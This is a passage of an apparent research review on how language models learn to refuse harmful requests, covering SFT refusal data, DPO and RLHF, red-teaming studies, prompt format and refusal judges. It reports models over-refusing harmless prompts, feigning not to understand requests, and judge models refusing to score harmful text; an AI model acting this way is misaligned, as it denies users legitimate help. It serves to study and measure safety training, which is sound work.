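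There is also no standard amount of refusal data that makes refusal dependable. With 100 refusal examples, about 9 percent of the training data, An and colleagues measured average refusal rates from 55 to 89 percent, depending on the base model and the general examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) is therefore too optimistic as a general guide when it credits Bianchi and colleagues with showing that about 5 percent refusal pairs is often enough for safe responses to about 95 percent of toxic prompts. The share of refusal examples doesn't predict over-refusal well either. Bianchi and colleagues' largest share was also about 9 percent, but it produced overcautious responses to more than half of safe prompts, compared with refusal rates of 12 to 22 percent for Llama 3.1. The two studies also differed in their base models, number of refusal examples and scoring.

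### What the examples teach

Ordinary SFT uses the same examples to teach a model that it should answer as an assistant, how to word a refusal, and which requests call for one.

A large part of the change is that the model takes on the role of an assistant. Human raters found about 5 percent of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B's answers to general instructions acceptable, compared with 99 percent after SFT on Alpaca.

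An and colleagues tested how much a model needs to learn about which requests to decline by removing the requests from the training data. In this method, called response tuning, the model trains only on answers, including refusals without the harmful prompts that led to them. If the model had learned nothing about when to refuse during pretraining, it should then refuse more or less at random.

After response tuning, which trains on responses without their instructions, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 40 percent of harmful requests when the data contained no refusals. With 500 refusals in the data, it refused 62 percent when the other responses came from Alpaca, 71 percent with Dolly and 85 percent with LIMA. Ordinary SFT on instruction-response pairs, also with 500 refusals, produced refusal rates of 91 percent with Alpaca, 92 percent with Dolly and 77 percent with LIMA. Including the instructions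 mattered more for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, which refused 45 percent of harmful requests after response tuning on Alpaca and 90 percent after ordinary SFT.

This supports the view that pretraining teaches a model to recognize many harmful requests and SFT teaches it what to do about them. It also fits the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning mostly teaches a style of response rather than new knowledge. But the refusals in this experiment gave reasons, so response tuning did not hide the requests completely. An answer that declines to help with a crime because crime is wrong reveals a good deal about the missing request.

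Models also copy the wording of their training data. MPT-7b-chat often responded to malicious instructions by saying it did not understand the question, and Bianchi and colleagues found that such replies are common in its training set. SFT can therefore teach a model to pretend not to understand a harmful request just as readily as to object to the harm.

### How wording affects over-refusal

Training on stock apologies might teach a model to refuse on weaker grounds than training on explanations would. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this by varying the form of the refusals while keeping the requests, base models and training settings fixed. They combined 1,024 Alpaca examples with 256 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' data, and edited the safe answers into several versions, including one that opened with a stock refusal before giving a reason and one that gave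 only the reason.

The results below are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers to safe prompts as failures to help.

| Form of the safety answers | Harmful AdvBench requests answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 2 | 39 |
| Stock refusal only | 3 | 48 |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 2 | 60 |
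| Fifteen varied refusals, then reason | 2 | 55 |
| Reason only | 2 | 71 |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4 | 80 |

All versions answered almost none of the AdvBench requests, but they differed greatly in how many safe prompts they answered. A count of refusals of harmful requests alone would not show this difference. The reason-only version did slightly worse on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests, where compliance rose from 2 to 6 percent.

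Kim and Kim argue that a fixed refusal teaches the model to react to surface features of a request, such as a violent verb, rather than to its meaning. Repetition itself seems to be part of the problem. When they opened every reason with "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal, the model answered only 44 percent of safe prompts.

They also attached the stock refusal only to training requests that contained one of five risky words, to test whether the model would then over-refuse prompts containing that word. The evidence is mixed. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 percent of safe prompts containing it, compared with 88 percent or more in the other versions. But compliance on prompts containing "money" fell from 60 to 42 percent even when the refusal was attached to a different word. Each test used only 50 prompts.

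Over-refusal also depends on the harmless examples in the training data. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their models over-refused because the data lacked safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. The experiments in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) support this explanation. Training with about 22,000 generic Alpaca examples led to strong over-refusal, while using 248 harmless examples written to share features with the harmful requests gave a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A model that sees violent verbs only in requests it should refuse is unlikely to learn that some requests containing them are harmless.

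Kim and Kim's setup is close to one of An and colleagues' runs, which added 200 of the same refusals to 1,000 Alpaca examples. The model from that run refused 25 percent of safe XSTest prompts, whereas Kim and Kim's standard version failed to help with 61 percent. Kim and Kim's stricter judge may explain part of the gap, and moving every stock refusal to the beginning of the answer may explain some of the rest.

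### The safety mixture in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 applies the same idea with far more data. For its safety examples, Lambert and colleagues combined 50,000 prompts each from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix with 10,983 from CoCoNot. The first two sources include direct and deceptively worded requests, both harmful and harmless. CoCoNot covers requests that a model should decline or question for reasons other than harm, for instance because they are incomplete, have no definite answer or treat the model as a person. It also contains similar-looking requests that the model should answer, and Lambert and colleagues found that such contrasts helped prevent over-refusal.

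The 8-billion-parameter SFT model scored 93.1 on safety with these three datasets and 74.7 without them, which is still fairly high for a model trained on none of the dedicated safety data.

Some of the remaining safety may come from the base model, and some from refusals elsewhere in the mixture, which includes 100,000 real conversations with GPT-4 from a dataset called WildChat. Lambert and colleagues removed 5.4 percent of WildChat because it matched prompts in the safety benchmarks, so its users had clearly made similar requests. GPT-4 probably refused some of them, and similar exchanges may remain. Yet removing WildChat while keeping the safety data raised the safety score slightly, to 95.2. A model trained without either would show whether WildChat's refusals matter when the safety data is absent.

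### The effect of the stage and the effect of its data

These experiments show that SFT on refusals is enough to make a model refuse much more often, but not that SFT as such produces refusals. SFT on purely helpful answers generally doesn't have that effect. Llama 3.1 8B refused 19 percent of AdvBench requests after SFT on Dolly or LIMA without added refusals, and 35 percent after SFT on Alpaca. Du and colleagues measured 21 percent for the base model on the same benchmark, though with a different setup.

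Fine-tuning on helpful examples may even make refusals rarer. Kissane and colleagues found that the LLaMA 1 7B base model refused about half of the harmful requests they gave it. Bianchi and colleagues found that the same model, after SFT on Alpaca alone, responded unsafely to 44 of 50 harmful requests. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different prompts and scoring, and in many of its refusals the base model claimed to be unable to help. Still, the effect is plausible, because training a model to answer every request also trains it to answer harmful ones.

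The role of data is especially clear in Lambert and colleagues' comparison of four models that had gone through SFT but no preference tuning. All four started from 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 or 3.1 base models. Their safety scores were 43.5 for RLHFlow SFT V2, 47.8 for MAmmoTH2, 70.7 for Tülu 2 and 93.1 for Tülu 3. Other training choices also varied, but with a spread of about 50 points, knowing that a model has gone through SFT is not a useful guide to how safe it will be.

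Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) isn't strictly necessary for consistent refusal. Kim and Kim gave base models a prompt containing five example exchanges, two of them about safety, without changing their weights. Llama 3.1 8B then complied with only 4 to 6 percent of AdvBench requests, and Mistral 7B with none. The prompt also told the model not to give harmful content, so the result can't be attributed to the examples alone. Still, a base model can refuse consistently when its context makes the expected behaviour clear. SFT makes that behaviour persist without the prompt, which matters a great deal in a deployed model.

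### Refusals that nobody announced

A dataset can contain refusals even if its creators never set out to include safety examples. Many instruction datasets contain answers written by chatbots that already refuse harmful requests, and a model trained on those answers may learn to refuse too. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of Vicuna, which picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals by training on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The gap between LLaMA 1 and Vicuna therefore reflects OpenAI's safety work as well as training to be helpful.

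Datasets written by people can contain refusals too. Guanaco, a chat model trained on conversations written by volunteers for the Open Assistant project, gave unsafe responses to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 for LLaMA trained on Alpaca. Bianchi and colleagues infer that the Open Assistant data contain some safety examples. Guanaco's prompt also described a polite, helpful assistant, which may have helped reduce its unsafe responses.

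An and colleagues' runs without added refusals may show the same effect. Gemma 2 9B refused 66 percent of unsafe XSTest prompts after SFT on Alpaca with GPT-4 answers, but 18 percent after SFT on Dolly, which was written by people. Hidden refusals in Alpaca would explain this difference. However, the model also refused 60 percent after SFT on LIMA, whose answers come mostly from people, so chatbot authorship cannot be the whole explanation. Counting the refusals in each training sample would help show whether they account for these differences.

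SFT may need very few examples of refusal if a model already knows how to refuse. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers suppressed refusal in models and then trained them further. SFT on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, largely restored refusal, although the researchers estimate that only about 0.1 percent of OpenOrca's answers are explicit refusals. RLHF did not undo the suppression. Its prompts came from a dataset with a similar share of refusals, but the training used only the prompts, so the model had no refusals to imitate. These results are consistent with the refusals in OpenOrca causing the recovery, but SFT and RLHF differ in other ways, and restoring a behaviour may take less data than teaching it.

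Outsiders often cannot check the training data for such refusals. According to *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), little is known about what instruction and preference datasets contain because most of them are proprietary. If a model's SFT data is undisclosed, a higher refusal rate after SFT could come from safety examples added deliberately, from refusals in supposedly general answers written by a chatbot, or from the base model's own tendency to refuse once it has learned to act as an assistant.

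## The view that preference tuning does the decisive work

SFT on refusals usually leaves a model that complies with some harmful requests and refuses some harmless ones. On a third view of where refusals come from, preference tuning corrects both mistakes, and SFT mainly prepares the model for it.

Unlike an SFT example, a preference pair includes a worse answer. The model itself often wrote that answer, so training can make its own mistakes less likely. Some pairs can also favour a helpful answer over a needless refusal, so developers can train the model on both which requests to decline and which to answer.

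In *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's second family of open-weight models, Touvron and colleagues make part of this case. People write example answers of uneven quality, and a model trained on them learns the poor ones too. Touvron and colleagues argue that people differ less when comparing two answers than when writing their own. A reward model therefore learns quickly which answers are worst, and reinforcement learning makes those answers rarer. This matters for safety because one bad answer to a harmful request can do damage even if the model handles the others well.

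### How one preference pair moves the probabilities

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked shed without the neighbour noticing. An SFT checkpoint gives 40 percent probability to a refusal, 45 percent to working instructions and 15 percent to something else, such as a suggestion to talk to the neighbour. For simplicity, this example treats each as a single response. The DPO pair marks the refusal as preferred and the instructions as rejected.

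The DPO loss depends only on how much training changes the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one. Suppose a model starts with a 40 percent chance of refusing, a 45 percent chance of giving harmful instructions and a 15 percent chance of giving some other response. If training triples the weight of the refusal, divides the weight of the instructions by three and leaves the other weight unchanged, the weights become 1.20, 0.15 and 0.15. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent. The odds of refusing rather than helping have risen ninefold, from 0.89 to 8.

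The mirror-image pair concerns a user who has lost the key to their own shed. The checkpoint is too cautious and refuses 45 percent of the time. In this pair, help is the preferred response and refusal is the rejected one, so the same threefold changes now favor help over refusal. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Request | Preferred answer | Refusal | Help | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
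| Neighbour's shed | Refusal | 40 → 80 | 45 → 10 | 15 → 10 |
| User's own shed | Help | 45 → 10 | 40 → 80 | 15 → 10 |

SFT can lower the probability of a bad answer, because probabilities add up to 1 and raising the refusal has to lower something else. But it pushes down every alternative in proportion to its current probability, whether or not it is harmful. In the first example, a small SFT step pushes down the harmful instructions (45 percent) three times as hard as the harmless alternative (15 percent). If the instructions had a probability of only 1 percent, SFT would barely push them down at all. DPO's first step pushes the rejected answer down exactly as hard as it pushes the preferred one up, however rare the rejected answer is. This gives DPO an advantage in removing rare failures, provided that the preference pairs include them. RLHF only partly shares this advantage, because the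 model has to produce a bad answer during training before a low reward can discourage it.

These calculations treat each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it to refuse one request can make it refuse others. Suppose training changes the log odds of refusing by $a + b$ on the harmful request and by $a - b$ on the harmless one. Here $a$ is a general shift towards refusal, and $b$ measures how much better the model separates the two requests. The combined DPO loss for the two pairs is

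$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(b+a)\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta(b-a)\big)$$

For any value of $b$, the combined loss is smallest when $a = 0$, and it keeps falling as $b$ grows. The two pairs together therefore reward the model only for distinguishing the requests. With the first pair alone, raising $a$ lowers the loss as much as raising $b$, so the model can reduce the loss by refusing everything more often.

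In SFT, a refusal to the harmful request and a helpful answer to its harmless look-alike also pull $a$ in opposite directions, which is why training on harmless look-alikes reduces over-refusal at that stage too. Preference tuning therefore isn't strictly necessary for placing the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, but unlike SFT, it also trains the model against an explicit bad answer.

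### Human feedback against prompting

The AI company Anthropic ran some of the first large experiments on preference tuning and harm. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful output from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The workers made 38,961 attempts, each a conversation of a few turns. At every turn they saw two responses and chose the more harmful one.

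At each size, Ganguli and colleagues compared four types of model:

- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt
- a prompted model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a rejection-sampling model, which wrote 16 responses with the prompted model and showed the worker the two that a preference model scored as least harmful
- an RLHF model, trained from the prompted model to score well on the same preference model

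They then scored each conversation by the assistant reply that the preference model rated most harmful. By this measure, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. The prompted models were little safer than the plain ones. Rejection sampling did best overall, and RLHF matched it at 52 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that preference information can do what a prompt full of good examples does not. It is much weaker evidence that RLHF beats SFT, because the comparison included no SFT model. The scoring also favours RLHF, since the preference model used for scoring was also used to train the RLHF model. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size for any type of model. Those ratings are also questionable, because when reviewers re-rated a sample of conversations on the same five-point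 scale, agreement was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect.

Rejection sampling leaves the prompted model's weights unchanged and only picks from responses that the model already gives. If 30 percent of those responses were harmless, at least two of 16 independent samples would be harmless about 97 percent of the time, and a preference model that ranked perfectly would put them first. So a model can look unsafe even though it can readily give safe answers, and preference tuning may not have to teach it those answers. However, Ganguli and colleagues thought that rejection sampling often avoided harm by being evasive, so its choices were not always good answers.

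Another result from Anthropic points the same way. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Small changes to the model would produce this relationship, because shifting its probabilities by a small amount $\delta$ changes reward in proportion to $\delta$ and KL divergence in proportion to $\delta^2$. They suggest that in this range RLHF may be concentrating the model on some of its existing behaviours rather than teaching it new skills, though they call the question "subtle, perhaps ill-defined".

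### Safety SFT and safety RLHF in Llama 2

Llama 2 went through both stages, so it is more direct evidence in the dispute. Meta's annotators wrote prompts that might draw out unsafe behaviour, together with safe answers. The model generalized quickly from these examples, and its safe responses were often more detailed than the average annotator's. After only a few thousand examples, the team switched entirely to RLHF. Annotators then compared several responses to each risky prompt and chose the safest, and the team trained a separate safety reward model on their choices.

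*Llama 2* compares two versions of the model on a request for a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars. An early SFT version wrote the email, and the latest RLHF version refused and explained why. This is only one prompt, and RLHF may not account for the whole difference. The two versions were many rounds of development apart, and the team had also used context distillation, in which a model answers risky prompts with a safety instruction in front of them and then trains on its own safer answers without the instruction.

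A closer comparison used two checkpoints from the RLHF process, one trained with the risky prompts and one without. The checkpoint trained with them scored higher on the safety test set and had fewer very low scores, while its helpfulness scores were about the same. This fits the claim that preference tuning removes the worst answers. However, Meta scored the answers with its own reward models, so the comparison has the same weakness as the Anthropic experiment.

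Touvron and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data from none to all of about 100,000 samples, while keeping 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed. More safety data raised the average safety score and gradually removed the most unsafe responses. They describe this as an experiment on the RLHF stage, but they trained each version from the pretrained model, using the data-mixing procedure from their section on SFT. The experiment is probably better evidence for the value of safety data than for the value of preference tuning.

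The red-teaming records show the gradual change more vividly. The earliest models produced harmful content without comment. Somewhat later models called the content inappropriate but supplied it anyway, and the red teamers reported that the latest models no longer did this. For the 7-billion-parameter model, successful attack prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds.

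Here too, safety data led the model to refuse some harmless prompts. When trained on all the safety data, it wrongly refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, and it rose with the amount of safety data. So the full Llama 2 process did not perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

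### When the preferences reward help

The main objection to this view is that preference tuning makes a model more likely to give whichever responses its raters preferred. If a rater marks the shed-breaking instructions as better than the refusal, the threefold changes in the first worked example reverse, taking the refusal from 80 percent back to 40 and the instructions from 10 percent back to 45.

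OpenAI's early work on RLHF put helpfulness first. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. On the main measure, human preference, contractors favored the resulting model, InstructGPT, over the SFT version, and at 175 billion parameters they preferred it to plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time.

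Safety did not improve in the same way. On 1,729 prompts designed to test for toxic text, human raters found the SFT version the least toxic of the three models they compared. This result may overstate SFT's safety, since raters also liked its outputs least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was producing very short or degenerate text. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic output, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The team had told labelers to put helpfulness first during training, even for potentially harmful requests, and they report that the model usually followed instructions that could lead to harm. The results therefore show that RLHF can make a model much better at following instructions without making it refuse harmful ones, but they don't test whether RLHF can teach refusal.

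Bai and colleagues tested the effect of the preferences more directly by collecting separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, which was then treated as the rejected one in training. The initial dataset had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Their models skipped ordinary SFT and went straight from context distillation to reinforcement learning.

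Preference models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, and those trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF models trained only for helpfulness were "far easier to red-team" than models trained for both. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from the same company, likewise describes the model trained on both as significantly more harmless than the one trained only for helpfulness. The models in each comparison went through the same stage of training, so the difference came from the preferences used.

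Some early models trained on both kinds of data gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question, for instance recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that "I can't answer that" is an easy way to score well on harmlessness, while being helpful is harder to learn. Their data made this worse. Workers had chosen the more harmful response at each turn, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem, much as adding the mirror-image pair does in the worked example.

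Results from later open checkpoints weakened the broad conclusion that preference tuning is what makes a model safe. Tülu 3 already scored high on safety after SFT alone, which left little room for DPO to improve it, and some Olmo and Tülu models gave unsafe responses more often after DPO. But these models weren't trained on preference pairs that people had labelled for safety, so their results don't refute the narrower claim that preference tuning on tens of thousands of human harmlessness judgments, as at Anthropic, reduces harm.

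### A recent test in Hausa

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) appears to strongly support the idea that preference tuning sets the boundary between requests a model answers and requests it refuses. The study used 10,000 examples from an English safety dataset, machine-translated into Hausa, a West African language with more than 200 million speakers. People corrected 3,000 of the translations, labeled as gold data in the study, and left the other 7,000 uncorrected.

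Lemofouet and colleagues tested each model on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, with Gemini as the judge. With gold data only, the SFT model wrongly refused 40.5 percent of the harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11.0 percent, while the reported refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at 100 percent. They conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse fluently and DPO teaches it when to refuse.

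The starting model's scores suggest a different reading. In the table, the helpfulness score gives full credit for a helpful answer to a harmless prompt and half credit for a partial one. The quality score rates the language of responses to harmful prompts in a similar way. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Helpfulness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
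| SFT, gold data | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| SFT then DPO, gold data | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| SFT, all data | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| SFT then DPO, all data | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

After DPO, the gold-data model scores almost exactly as it did before SFT on all three measures. DPO seems to have undone the effects of SFT, including the gain in fluency. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already fine-tuned, so it was not a base model in the usual sense.

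The 100 percent refusal rate for all five models includes responses that didn't decline the request, because the judge only had to label each response safe or unsafe. When asked how to steal from a shop, the starting model and both DPO models rambled about the shop without refusing. Lemofouet and colleagues recognize this problem in the starting model and attribute its apparent safety to its weak Hausa. The same explanation should apply to the DPO models, whose responses were about as poor.

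The scores on harmless prompts are also inconsistent. The judge was supposed to label each response as helpful, partial or refused. If the gold-data DPO model refused 11.0 percent, the remaining 89.0 percent would earn at least half credit, for a helpfulness score of 44.5 or more. The reported score is 25.5, and the other four rows have the same problem. At least one of the two measures must therefore differ from its description.

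The training data give little reason to expect DPO to improve the model's judgment. The preference pairs came from a safety dataset, and the study describes none in which a helpful answer is preferred to a needless refusal. Lemofouet and colleagues argue that DPO widened the gap between refusing and complying, which would explain more refusals of harmful requests but not fewer refusals of harmless ones. The DPO model's behaviour returned so close to the starting model's that it would be worth ruling out a software error, such as running the DPO model without the weights from the SFT stage.

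The SFT result is clearer. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples, without any preference tuning, lowered wrongful refusals from 40.5 to 24.5 percent and produced the best quality score of the five models.

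## How prompt format and scoring change the comparison

In the Hausa experiment, rambling answers counted as refusals. Base models also ramble, so the same scoring mistake can distort any comparison that starts from a base model. The views described so far disagree first about how often base models refuse, and that rate depends heavily on how researchers write the prompt and score the response.

### The same request can be a different input

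Chat software wraps each request in a chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens and role labels that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Fine-tuning teaches a model to respond after those markers, but a base model may never have seen them. When requests were in Gemma's chat template, the Gemma 2 9B base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense. The Qwen 1.5 0.5B base model had no trouble with Qwen's template.

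Using the same prompt format for every checkpoint can therefore put the base model at a disadvantage if the format is the chat template, or the tuned models if it is plain text. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 and Gemma chat models fulfilled harmful requests 7 to 30 percentage points more often when the prompt lacked the template's markers, while Llama 3 models hardly changed.

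Researchers can also give each checkpoint the format that suits it. Latif and colleagues used a raw completion prompt for the Olmo 3 base model and chat templates for the later stages. This measures each checkpoint roughly as people would use it, but the difference between base and tuned then has two parts. If $R(m,f)$ is the refusal rate of model $m$ in format $f$, then

$$R(\text{tuned},\text{chat}) - R(\text{base},\text{plain}) = \underbrace{R(\text{tuned},\text{chat}) - R(\text{base},\text{chat})}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{R(\text{base},\text{chat}) - R(\text{base},\text{plain})}_{\text{format}}$$

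Suppose a base model refuses 10 percent of harmful requests in plain text and 40 percent in the chat format, while the tuned model refuses 70 percent in plain text and 95 percent in the chat format. Testing the base model in plain text and the tuned model in the chat format would give a gap of 85 points. The gap is 55 points with the chat format for both models and 60 with plain text for both, so 25 to 30 of the 85 points come from the difference in format.

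Real effects of prompt format can be larger. When the prompt only labelled the user and the assistant, Pythia 12B refused 13 percent of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. With the same weights, it refused 100 percent after a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation, that described an AI assistant giving helpful, detailed and polite answers. This 87-point increase is about twice the average gap between base models and their chat versions in the earlier test on JailbreakBench.

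Many of the new refusals were statements that the model did not understand or could not help, so they do not show that Pythia had recognized every request as harmful. The check also covered only harmful requests, so Pythia might have refused harmless ones just as often.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies signal detection theory to this problem. The theory separates how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability) from how readily it refuses in general (bias). If $H$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests, $F$ the rate on harmless ones and $z$ the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, the standard measures are

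$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination between safe and unsafe prompts, and a lower $c$ means more refusal of both. In Wang and colleagues' XSTest results, the Olmo 3 base model refused 56.3 percent of unsafe prompts and 5.5 percent of safe ones when its response had no fixed opening, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.8 and a $c$ of about 0.7. When the response was made to start with an apology, the rates were 99.4 and 89.1 percent, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.3 and a $c$ of about −1.9. The apology made the model refuse nearly every unsafe prompt, but it also made the model somewhat worse at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. The title of the 2026 paper indicates that system prompts also mainly shift bias ($c$), which may be what happened to Pythia.

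Prompt format matters much less when both models in a comparison were fine-tuned with the same template. For instance, a difference in format cannot explain the jump in refusals that An and colleagues produced by adding 100 refusals to the Dolly data. Format is most likely to distort the comparison between the base model and the first tuned checkpoint.

### What each kind of judge counts

The simplest way to score refusals is to search for stock phrases. Some rules check only how a response begins, as in the JailbreakBench test of base models. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) instead counts a response as a refusal if a listed phrase appears anywhere in it. This catches late refusals, but it also counts a harmful answer as a refusal if a character in a story says "I cannot".

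Both rules miss soft refusals, which decline without a stock phrase. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a phrase detector missed most soft refusals and most unsafe responses. It labelled fewer than 1 percent of all responses unsafe.

Phrase lists can also go out of date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals, while models from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4 percent. A list that relies on apologies would make the newer models look less safe than they are.

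Phrase matching works better when the models word their refusals similarly. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two groups of fine-tuned models whose base models differed only in the last part of pretraining. It scores refusals on the unsafe XSTest prompts with both phrase matching and a trained refusal classifier. The two groups differed by 13.2 points under one method and 12.2 under the other. A base model and its chat version are harder to compare with phrase matching, because fine-tuning changes how a model words a refusal as well as how often it refuses.

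A refusal classifier such as WildGuard labels a response by the meaning of the whole text. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that, on XSTest responses where human annotators agreed, WildGuard matched their label 96.3 percent of the time and phrase matching 90.0 percent. The annotators disagreed on about 11 percent of responses, and most of the disputed responses that WildGuard labelled as refusals were cases of partial compliance.

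A harmfulness judge checks whether the response gives substantial help with the request. Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 responses by hand. They counted a response as fulfilment if it contained real help, even after an apology, and everything else as refusal, including nonsense and repetition of the request. They then compared automatic judges with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

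| Judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.39 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 0.54 |
| WildGuard | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on human labels | 0.81 |

Kappa can be much lower than simple agreement when one label is rare. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, two judges labeled 250 responses for unsafe compliance and agreed on 95.2 percent of them, but kappa was only 0.67 because few responses were unsafe.

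WildGuard may detect refusals well despite its modest score in the table. Its refusal label measures something different from what the table scores, and half of the responses were to reworded, translated or encoded requests, which often led to nonsense. The fine-tuned Mistral judge also had an advantage because its 2,640 training labels came from the same collection as these responses. Some judges failed because they refused to judge the harmful material, as Llama 3 8B often did when Xie and colleagues asked it to reason step by step first.

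The choice of judge can change both the size and the direction of a difference between models. Latif and colleagues scored the same Olmo 3 checkpoints on SORRY-Bench with Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, and with the benchmark's own fine-tuned Mistral judge. From the base model to the Instruct SFT checkpoint, the unsafe rate fell thirteenfold under Haiku, from 39.0 to 3.0 percent, and about fourfold under Mistral, from 55.4 to 14.2 percent. Under Haiku, the Instruct DPO checkpoint had a lower unsafe rate than the RL-Zero model trained on instruction-following (5.3 versus 10.3 percent), but under Mistral it had a higher one (24.9 versus 18.1 percent).

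Judges also make some kinds of error more often than others. In a check of 500 responses from audio-language models, *SARSteer* (2025) reports that the judge flagged 43 of 314 safe responses as unsafe and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. The false alarms came from responses that mentioned a dangerous topic without giving harmful content. If $f$ is the false alarm rate and $m$ the miss rate, a true unsafe rate $u$ appears as

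$$\hat{u} = u(1-m) + (1-u)f$$

With these error rates, true unsafe rates of 40 percent for a base model and 5 percent for a tuned one would appear as about 48 and 18 percent, shrinking the gap from 35 points to 30. *SARSteer* concludes that such errors can only hide improvement, but that holds only if the false alarm rate is similar for both models. A base model that rambles about the topic of the request may set off many more false alarms than a tuned model that declines in one sentence, which could make the gap look too large.

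### One hundred outputs scored three ways

The following invented example gives 100 harmful requests to three checkpoints of one model.

| Type of response | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock phrase | 10 | 65 | 40 |
| Refusal in other words | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Usable harmful help | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Repetition of the request | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonsense | 35 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher could turn these responses into an unsafe rate in at least three ways. The table gives each result as a percentage.

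| Scoring method | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every response without a stock phrase is unsafe | 90 | 35 | 60 |
| Harmful help as a share of all responses | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Harmful help as a share of coherent responses | 57 | 30 | 25 |

Each scoring method makes a different checkpoint look safest. Phrase matching makes it the SFT model, because the DPO model often refuses in wording that the phrase list misses. The base model looks safest when harmful answers are counted as a share of all responses, because it fails to answer most requests. When repetitive and nonsensical responses are excluded, the DPO model looks safest, because the base model helped with 20 of the 35 requests it answered coherently.

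The share of all responses that are harmful is the right measure of how much harmful help a user would get from one attempt. The share of coherent responses that are harmful is closer to what the model does when it can answer. But a base model may respond coherently only to simple or familiar requests, in which case this second measure compares the two checkpoints on different sets of requests. Reporting the full counts lets readers calculate both shares.

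### Kinds of non-compliance under one label

Responses correctly labeled as refusals can still differ in ways that matter here. Li and colleagues classify each response as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance based on what it delivers, regardless of whether it announces a refusal. They then sort the non-compliant responses by the reason given: none, a lack of ability, the developer's policy, or the harm or wrongness of the act. They also record whether the response declines openly or leaves the user to infer the refusal, for example by answering a harmless version of the request.

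Sixteen chat models received 200 harmful prompts. They complied fully in 17 percent of cases, complied partially in 4 percent, and did not comply in 77 percent. In the remaining cases, a safety filter blocked the request. Of the non-compliant responses, 70 percent objected on ethical or legal grounds, 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited policy, and 1 percent claimed a lack of ability.

Claims of inability were common in the refusals of the base models Pythia and LLaMA 1, but they are very rare in these chat models. A binary label doesn't distinguish refusals that claim inability from other refusals, so a rise in the refusal rate from base to chat model could hide a change in why the model declines.

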